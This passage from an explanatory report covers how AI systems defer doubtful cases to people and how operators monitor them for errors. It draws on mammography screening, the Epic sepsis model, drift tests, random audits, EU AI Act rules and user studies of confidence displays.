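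Johnsen and colleagues recommend a different rule, which is to choose the threshold with the highest Matthews correlation coefficient. With $TP$ for flagged errors, $FP$ for flagged right answers, $FN$ for missed errors and $TN$ for right answers that pass, it is

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the flags are no better than chance. It is high only if the flags catch most errors and raise few false alarms. In the example it is 0.33 for 200 deferred cases and 0.27 for 400, so this rule would favor deferring 200, although deferring 400 leaves fewer errors. The coefficient measures how good the flags are and doesn't account for the person who handles them, but it guards against a queue full of false alarms, which reviewers may learn to dismiss.

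### When people find the same cases hard

The example assumes that the person is as accurate on doubtful cases as on others. This is often too generous, because some cases, such as blurred scans, are hard for people as well as for the system. If the person fixes only 35% of the 60 errors and changes 15% of the 140 right answers to wrong ones, they remove 21 errors and add 21, so reviewing the 200 cases leaves the total at 100 errors. Sending cases to the person at random would then work better, provided they kept their original rates on ordinary cases.

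A rule that uses only the model's confidence can't detect this problem. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a program that uses past cases to learn when clinicians do better than the model. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It doesn't need the image, and it works with a commercial model that only its maker can alter.

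Deferral changes the result only if the clinician and the model disagree. Suppose the model finds no disease in patients with a score of $z$. Deferring them will catch some people who are ill and wrongly recall some who are healthy. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on sensitivity, the share of ill people whom screening detects, and $1-\lambda$ the weight on specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Deferring at $z$ is worthwhile if

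$$\lambda \, p(z, \text{clinician finds disease} \mid \text{ill}) > (1-\lambda)\, p(z, \text{clinician finds disease} \mid \text{healthy})$$

For example, suppose 4% of all ill people score in a certain range and have disease that a clinician would detect, while 3% of all healthy people score in that range and would be wrongly recalled by the clinician. Sending cases in that range to the clinician raises sensitivity by 4 percentage points and lowers specificity by 3. This is worth doing if sensitivity and specificity matter equally, but not if specificity matters twice as much.

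These shares are hard to estimate because disease is rare. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted their rule for British breast screening on 12,169 cases, of which only 243 were cancers. With so few cancers, many thresholds can fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates, and the researchers used further held-out cases to choose how much smoothing to apply.

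On past records from British cancer screening, CoDoC would have reduced false positives by 25% and clinical work by 66% compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, while detecting cancer at the same rate. With chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial models. For the other two, the researchers found that no deferral rule based on the model's score could have achieved a significant improvement. A sensible first use of past records is therefore to check whether deferral can help. CoDoC made no decisions about patients in any of these tests, and Google DeepMind (2023), which developed it with Google Research, called the medical settings hypothetical.

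### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides a limited guarantee about new cases, which an ordinary threshold does not. The system returns a set of answers instead of one, and the set contains the true answer with a probability that engineers choose in advance, such as 90%.

To compute the cut-off, engineers take $n$ calibration cases that the model did not train on and whose true answers they know. Each case gets a score of

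$$s_i = 1 - p_i(\text{true answer})$$

which is high if the model gave the true answer a low probability. Engineers sort the scores from lowest to highest. If they will accept sets that miss the true answer a share $\alpha$ of the time, the cut-off $q$ is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least $1-q$.

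With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha$ = 10%, $k$ is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.80. The set then contains every answer with a probability of at least 20%:

| Probabilities (cat, dog, horse) | Set |
|---|---|
| 95%, 4%, 1% | Cat |
| 55%, 40%, 5% | Cat or dog |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | Cat, dog or horse |

A system could decide the first picture itself and send the other two to a person.

The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any position among the 100 scores. It therefore falls in the first 90 positions 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the set contains the true answer. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets, so more cases go to a person.

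The argument holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. If a hospital replaces its scanner and the model gives true answers lower probabilities on the new images, the sets will omit the true answer more than 10% of the time, and nothing in the output will show it. Engineers then have to collect new calibration cases and recompute the cut-off.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose a system handles 900 adults and 100 children, and its sets contain the true answer for 95% of the adults but only 45% of the children. Then 855 + 45 = 900 of the 1,000 sets are correct, which meets a 90% guarantee even though the sets are wrong for most of the children. Using a separate cut-off for each group fixes this, if there are enough calibration cases from each.

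The 90% applies to all cases, not just the ones the system decides. Suppose that out of 1,000 sets, the system decides the 700 that contain one answer and defers the 300 that contain several. If 297 of the deferred sets include the correct answer, only 603 of the 700 single answers need to be right for the total to reach 900. The selective risk, which is the error rate among decided cases, would then be about 14%. Someone who wants to limit those errors has to measure them directly.

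### Breast screening in simulation

Mammography suits deferral because most scans are normal, and many European programmes have two radiologists read each one. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated a system with two thresholds. A model gave each examination a score from 0 to 1. The simulation counted examinations below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper threshold as suspicious. For the rest, it used the decision a radiologist had made at the time.

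The researchers set the thresholds on validation data and then tested them on 82,851 examinations from two German screening sites that had played no part in developing the model. The last four rows of the table keep the upper threshold fixed and change the lower one:

| | Share correctly settled as normal by the model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
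| Model alone | – | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Model and radiologist | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| Model and radiologist, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Model and radiologist | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Model and radiologist | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

The model alone performed worse than a radiologist, but in the main setting the two combined performed better than either alone. The model's AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.951 on all the examinations and 0.982 on those where it was confident. Sending more examinations to radiologists raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, because radiologists caught cancers that the model would have missed but also suspected cancer in more healthy women.

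The simulation included only cancers that screening had found, so it couldn't measure performance on cancers that both radiologists had missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident decision by the software, right or wrong. Vara, the company that makes the software, paid for the study and employed some of the researchers.

### Breast screening in live use

Vara's software later went into live use at 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women who attended between July 2021 and February 2023. The developers had set the thresholds on separate past data, aiming to tag 60% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. In live use, the software tagged 56.7% as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, so the thresholds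 transferred well.

Radiologists still read every examination. The "normal" tag appeared in their worklist, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those where the model wasn't confident either way. If a radiologist passed an examination as normal that the model had scored as highly suspicious, the software showed a warning and marked the suspicious region.

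Radiologists used the software for 260,739 of the women. They saw 2,233 warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the model had tagged as normal. The true number could be higher, because any cancers the radiologists also missed would be discovered only later.

After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and radiologists did not recall more women for further tests. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to another program for the rest, which put more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues changed their planned analysis to correct for this.

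They also used data from live use to simulate what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 to determine how many radiologists would read it. Those scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader, which means about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that the arrangement detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with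 no significant increase in false positives and 44.2% less reading.

Higher detection could partly reflect small cancers that would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. Some are silent failures of screening, because the woman had received a normal result. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the group with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result makes it unlikely that removing the second reader caused many more cancers to be missed.

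Screening programmes have begun to use such systems routinely. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* lists the Danish capital region, Hungary and some US clinics as users. In Denmark, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading workload fell by 33.5%. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed.

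Proposals to remove people from some cases altogether are still based on past data. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which software would decide which scans a radiologist sees. The software could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Two radiologists normally read each scan, so this would leave an average of about 0.6 readings per scan, and at least 40% of scans would have no human reader.

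The same threshold can also select different cases after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared version 1.7 of the software used in MASAI with version 2.1, using past Norwegian examinations. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would send more of these cancers to two readers. The share of interval cancers, which screening had not found, that scored 10 barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. More than half of them would still have gone to one reader, though some were probably not visible at the time. A programme that updates its software needs to check its thresholds again, even if the scores still run from 1 to 10.

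### Language model pipelines that withhold records

Many organisations use language models to extract facts from large collections of documents. A common safeguard is to withhold a record when a check casts doubt on it. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (2026) compared six such checks, including voting among several answers and having the model correct itself. Voting and self-correction only separated doubtful records from the others, and did not improve accuracy by repairing wrong ones.

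This can look like an improvement if the operator measures accuracy only on the records that the pipeline releases. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 records and gets 850 right. A check then withholds 150, of which 100 are wrong and 50 are right:

| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Records released | 1,000 | 850 |
| Right records released | 850 | 800 |
| Accuracy of released records | 85% | 94% |
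| Yield (right records released, as a share of all records) | 85% | 80% |

Accuracy has risen by 9 points, but the pipeline now delivers 50 fewer correct records. That may be worthwhile if a wrong record does more harm than a missing one, or if people can review the 150 withheld records. InfoQ recommends that operators track yield as well as accuracy, because later checks can't pass on more correct records than the first extraction step produces.

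InfoQ's result seems to conflict with the experiment in which voting among nine answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics, but the difference probably comes from the tasks. Voting corrects an error if most attempts avoid it, as they often do with arithmetic slips. If a document is ambiguous or badly scanned, every attempt may make the same error, or no answer may win a majority. In InfoQ's tests, fixed rules written in ordinary code did better than checks by paid models. InfoQ recommends replacing generated text with a lookup where possible, for example by taking a product's code from a database instead of having a model write it.

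Withholding records also creates a queue, which can be too long for people to review. *Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events* (Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues) describes a system that looks for suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts in Spanish health records. A small, fast model classifies each record first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the record goes to a larger model or to a person. The system passed on only 9% of records, but in a database of more than 2 billion, that is more than 180 million records. Reviewing them at one minute each would take more than 3 million hours.

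Martínez-Alcalá and colleagues acknowledge that people can't review that many records and propose adding another language model to check the uncertain ones. InfoQ's results suggest that this extra model may be better at sorting the queue than at shortening it. The alternative is to lower the threshold until the available staff can review the whole queue, but this leaves more of the uncertain records to the small model and raises the selective risk.

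## How do operators find errors that no single case reveals?

When staff can't review every doubtful case, a system decides some of them without review. Operators can still detect problems by examining those cases as a group. If a hospital's model misses a third of the patients it should flag, no individual score looks wrong, but comparing several hundred scores with what later happened to the patients would show the problem. This comparison requires correct answers, which are often slow and expensive to get. Operators therefore also use cheaper checks that don't require correct answers, but these catch fewer kinds of failure.

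### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A drift test compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference batch, often taken from the model's validation data. Unlike an anomaly score, which applies to a single input, a drift test can detect a change across the batch even if every input looks ordinary. For example, a clinic might start to see twice as many elderly patients.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for comparing one number at a time. For each possible value $z$, it compares the share of reference cases at or below $z$ with the share of new cases at or below $z$. The result is the largest gap:

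$$D = \max_z \,\bigl|F_{\text{reference}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier gave a "cat" probability of 50% or less to 60% of last year's pictures and 75% of this month's. If no other value of $z$ gives a larger gap, $D$ is 0.15. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 21% of the time with 100 pictures in each batch, but almost never with 1,000.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways to run such tests on small pictures of digits and objects. The best method overall ignored the pixels and tested the classifier's output probabilities, one class at a time. Ten classes mean ten tests and ten chances of a false alarm, so the researchers divided the usual 5% significance level by ten. The table shows how often this method detected four of the changes they made:

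| Change to the new images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate rotation, shifting and zooming | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Strong random noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Fewer images of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Slight random noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |

The method also missed more changes when they affected only some of the inputs. With 1,000 images and all types of change combined, it detected 84% of changes that affected every image and 54% of those that affected one in ten. A drift test is therefore most useful for large, widespread changes, such as a new camera or a broken data feed.

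### Harmless changes and invisible ones

A drift test can't show whether a change matters. When Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and tested it on the same objects from the other, the drift test detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. The drift test also found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were interchangeable. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

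To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, the researchers trained a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. They then checked the original model's answers on the inputs the second classifier most confidently identified as new. This check requires knowing the correct answers, but only for 0.1% to 1% of the batch.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A test at the 5% level, run once a day, would raise about 18 a year even if nothing changed.

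More seriously, the right answers can change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells customers they have 30 days to return goods, and the shop cuts the limit to 14. Customers ask the same questions and the chatbot gives the same answers, but those answers are now wrong for anyone who bought something 20 days ago. No test of the inputs or outputs can detect this. A drift test also cannot reveal that a model was poor from the start, because it only compares the present with the past.

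### Average confidence and accuracy without labels

If a model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy. An operator who sees average confidence fall from 92% to 85% can therefore suspect that accuracy has fallen by about 7 percentage points. This check takes almost no effort and catches failures that lower the model's confidence, such as those caused by blurred scans.

It misses failures that leave confidence high, such as those of Hein and colleagues' image classifier on photographs of house numbers.

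A more refined estimate uses a threshold. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 checked cases, and exactly 100 of those cases have confidence below 72%. If 180 of the next 1,000 cases fall below 72%, the engineers estimate an error rate of 18%. This can work even if the model's percentages are badly calibrated, because the 100 low-confidence cases don't have to be the same cases as the 100 errors. But it assumes that the link between confidence and accuracy is the same for the new cases.

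Operators can also run two models on the same cases. If each case has one right answer and the models disagree on 12% of cases, at least one model is wrong in each of those. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 12%, so at least one model has an error rate of 6% or more. The models can also agree on a wrong answer, so a low disagreement rate doesn't show that either model is accurate.

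All these estimates depend on assumptions that unlabelled data can't confirm. The questions, answers and confidence scores were identical before and after the shop changed its returns policy, so any estimate calculated from them would also be the same.

### Random audits

A random audit makes fewer assumptions. Someone picks outputs at random and checks each one against the right answer. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ outputs is $(1-p)^n$. At an error rate of 1%, the chance that 300 outputs contain no errors is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An auditor who finds none in 300 can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after an audit with no errors is

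$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Outputs checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Even if the sample contains no errors, the true error rate could be just below 1%, and at that rate a system that makes a million decisions a month would get nearly 10,000 wrong.

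The limit applies to the system as a whole, so small groups need their own samples. If 2% of cases involve children, an audit of 300 cases will include about six such cases. Finding no errors in those six shows only that the error rate for children is below about 39%.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If auditors catch only 70% of errors, finding none in 300 outputs puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.4% instead of 1%. Auditors who judge outputs by how plausible they seem may do much worse. For example, an auditor would probably have had to look up the fixture to discover that the West Midlands Police report included an invented football match.

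An audit that compares outputs with up-to-date correct answers can catch the shop's outdated returns policy, which the cheaper checks miss. It is likely to miss very rare errors, since a sample of 300 outputs has only a 3% chance of including an error that occurs once in 10,000. A monthly audit may also leave a new fault undiscovered for weeks.

### Why checking only doubtful cases is not enough

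Reviewing the cases that a system defers does not reveal its confident errors, because the deferred cases are the ones with low confidence. Many operators already do this review and might mistake it for an audit.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a month and sends the 1,000 with the lowest confidence scores to people, who find 200 errors. The other 9,000 contain 180 errors that nobody sees. Then a supplier changes a product code, and the number of errors in the unreviewed cases rises to 900. The review queue still contains 1,000 cases and 200 errors, so the reviewers see no change. A random sample of 300 from the other 9,000 would contain about 6 errors before the change and about 30 after it. Operators who can check only a few hundred cases should therefore reserve some of that effort for high-confidence cases.

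### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of health-record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

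In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with what happened to patients at the university's hospital. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the model's AUROC was only 0.63.

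Epic had reported figures of 0.76 to 0.83, which Hospital Pharmacy Europe wrongly describes as the share of sepsis cases that the model identified. The publication also reports the researchers' estimate that clinicians who followed the alerts would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

The gap arose partly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it used billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a high score could partly reflect their judgement.

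The model's performance varied by site. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests, from slightly worse than chance to as good as Epic had reported. A drift test at a hospital with poor results might have found no change, because the model could have performed poorly there from the first day.

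Epic released a second version in November 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently in the background. To compare the two, the researchers set each system's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

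| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 did better at every site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

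These results leave out some of the hardest cases. Version 2 is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The researchers also identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so they could not count cases that staff never recognised or treated, including any that the model also missed.

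By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan evaluation.

### What NIST and the EU ask for

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers to explain what makes monitoring difficult. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. The report sets no requirements.

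For the first category, practitioners reported that they often lacked correct answers to check outputs against, an agreed baseline, and a rule for how large a deviation should prompt action. Some didn't know what to do after detecting an anomaly. Rao and colleagues also record a warning that users may ignore automated requests for feedback unless they are unhappy. Such feedback can reveal particular faults, but operators can't use it to estimate an error rate because it isn't a random sample.

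The main duties in the EU's AI Act are not yet in force. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* explains that the makers of high-risk systems must design them for human oversight. Overseers must also be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

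These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after they go on sale, and to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" performance data throughout each system's lifetime. It lets providers choose their methods and does not specify a drift test, an audit size or an acceptable error rate. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

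The postponement did not mention Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, concludes that the article has applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in some regulated products. If so, it probably has little effect yet, because it is meant to check compliance with requirements that have been postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

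## Does showing a model's confidence help people catch its errors?

Many operators show users a confidence score or a warning and leave them to decide which outputs to trust. In experiments, these signals usually change how often people accept a model's answers, but they often don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They helped most when they differed clearly between right and wrong answers, or when people got feedback that let them learn what the signals meant. People also need knowledge or evidence that the model lacks, and time to use it, but researchers have tested this less directly.

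### Caution and discernment

Someone who accepts fewer wrong outputs isn't necessarily better at spotting them, because they may be accepting fewer outputs of every kind. A better measure, discerning acceptance, is the difference between two rates:

$$D = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, call this "action discrimination". Suppose a user accepts 90% of right outputs and 80% of wrong ones. After the developer adds a warning, the rates fall to 70% and 60%. If 80 of 100 outputs are right, the results are:

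| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Discerning acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 10 points |
| With the warning | 56 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 10 points |

The user now rejects four more wrong outputs, but also 16 more right ones. Wrong outputs make up a fifth of these extra rejections, the same as their share of all outputs, so the warning has made the user more cautious without making them better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. The extra caution could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

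Accepting or rejecting an answer can also be scored as a yes-or-no signal of whether it is correct. The AUROC is then 0.5 + D/2, where D is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. A difference of 10 points gives an AUROC of only 0.55. The difference was about 67 points when Niessen and colleagues' laboratory volunteers judged their own answers.

Researchers have often measured how much people trust a model or agree with it, rather than whether they catch its errors. Both trust and agreement can rise without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 experiments since 2018 that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Interventions such as explanations improved reliance in seven of these studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.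 Twenty of the 22 tested novices.

### Doubt without a better answer

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether other people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They made their own prediction and then chose between it and a model's. Half of the participants also saw the model's well-calibrated confidence, written as the number of times out of 10 that it was right about similar people.

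Participants who saw the model's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the scores trusted the model about equally at every confidence level. Yet the two groups' final predictions were about equally accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model even on the cases where its confidence was lowest. A low confidence score gave them a reason to doubt the model's answer but didn't help them find a better one.

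An invented example shows how much it can matter whether a reviewer makes the same errors as the model. A model gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and two reviewers each get 20 wrong. The first reviewer's 20 errors include all 10 of the model's, so even a perfect warning would only lead this reviewer to replace one wrong answer with another. The second reviewer makes errors only on cases the model gets right, so the same warning would let this reviewer fix all 10 of the model's errors.

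The experiment was a weak test of this explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave some participants an extra fact, marital status, that the model did not use, but it made no significant difference. The fact may have offered too little advantage, since the model was almost as accurate without it (83%) as with it (84%). Each of the eight groups also had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

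In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) asked 135 people to identify objects in 192 blurred or distorted pictures, first alone and then with advice from one of three classifiers. One was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw all 16 possible answers, shaded darker where the classifier was more confident.

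Showing a classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 82% of the time with the best classifier and about 75% with the worst.

The least accurate classifier also had the worst calibration, so its confidence scores may have misled people. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues could not separate the effect of poor calibration from that of low accuracy. The shaded display may also have mattered because it gave people several possible answers to consider instead of one.

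### When labels match the answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) controlled the confidence labels directly. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right only about 26% of the time, so good advice could help them a lot.

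On eight puzzles, correct advice was labeled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Advice on the remaining five was labeled medium confidence.

Reversed labels caused both kinds of error. Participants followed wrong advice more often when it came with high confidence. When right advice came with low confidence, those whose first answer was wrong kept it more often than they switched to the right one.

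The matching labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated", had what is usually called perfect discrimination, meaning that confidence was always higher for correct answers than for errors. The reversed labels were the exact opposite. Real confidence scores fall between these extremes, so neither result is a good estimate of a real score's effect.

The experiment also had no group without labels, so it can't show whether labels are better than none. Each puzzle came with the same advice and label for every participant, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. The clearest result is that people followed the labels whether or not they were accurate.

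### More detail can mean less checking

A single confidence score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed confidence information helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer written in advance by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants answered each question yes or no, and could first follow links in the answer or search the web.

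One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw individual words highlighted in red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with an uncertainty score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. The fourth saw a single bar showing uncertainty for the whole answer.

| Uncertainty shown | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
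|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |
| Each step of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |

Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often, by about six points for both right and wrong answers. It therefore made them less cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The differences between the groups in this ability were not statistically significant, although the figure for the whole-answer bar looks worse than the others. The differences in accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7%, were not significant either.

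The reasoning diagram reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for those who saw no uncertainty. They also followed fewer links, but the size of that drop is unclear because the published figures for links are inconsistent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram seemed clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. One participant similarly wrote that the AI tool had already summarised the key information.

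The diagram may have directed some of the remaining checking to the right places, since people who saw it searched more often when the answer was wrong. But they were no more accurate overall. The quality of the uncertainty estimates may also have been a problem. Villavicencio and colleagues wanted to reflect how language models behave in practice, so they did not limit the questions to ones with good estimates.

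Even experienced professionals can misread a display of uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed 16 hospital staff a tool that forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who regularly planned shifts. One version of the tool showed the range of likely values as a shaded band around the forecast line, so a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

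When asked which days had the least certain forecast of absences, many participants looked at the height of the band instead of its width. Participants averaged 0.31 on this question, on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. They scored 0.94 when asked which days needed a change in staffing, so they could read the rest of the display well. A note explaining the band did not solve the problem.

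The band also lowered people's confidence in their decisions, from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain. But participants identified the days needing action about equally well with and without the band, and some didn't know what to do with the extra information. One planner suggested using it to schedule spare staff on days when the forecast of absences was uncertain. The experiment did not test whether people could catch wrong forecasts, and the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the results are mainly evidence about how people read such displays.

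### What readers think a model knows

A language model can also show uncertainty through its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' own confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. The readers' confidence was less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

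The researchers then chose explanations whose wording matched each model's confidence. This narrowed both gaps for all three models they tested, though readers' confidence generally remained less well calibrated than the models'. Such wording can help if the model's underlying confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

Wording may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

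### Hedges in the right places

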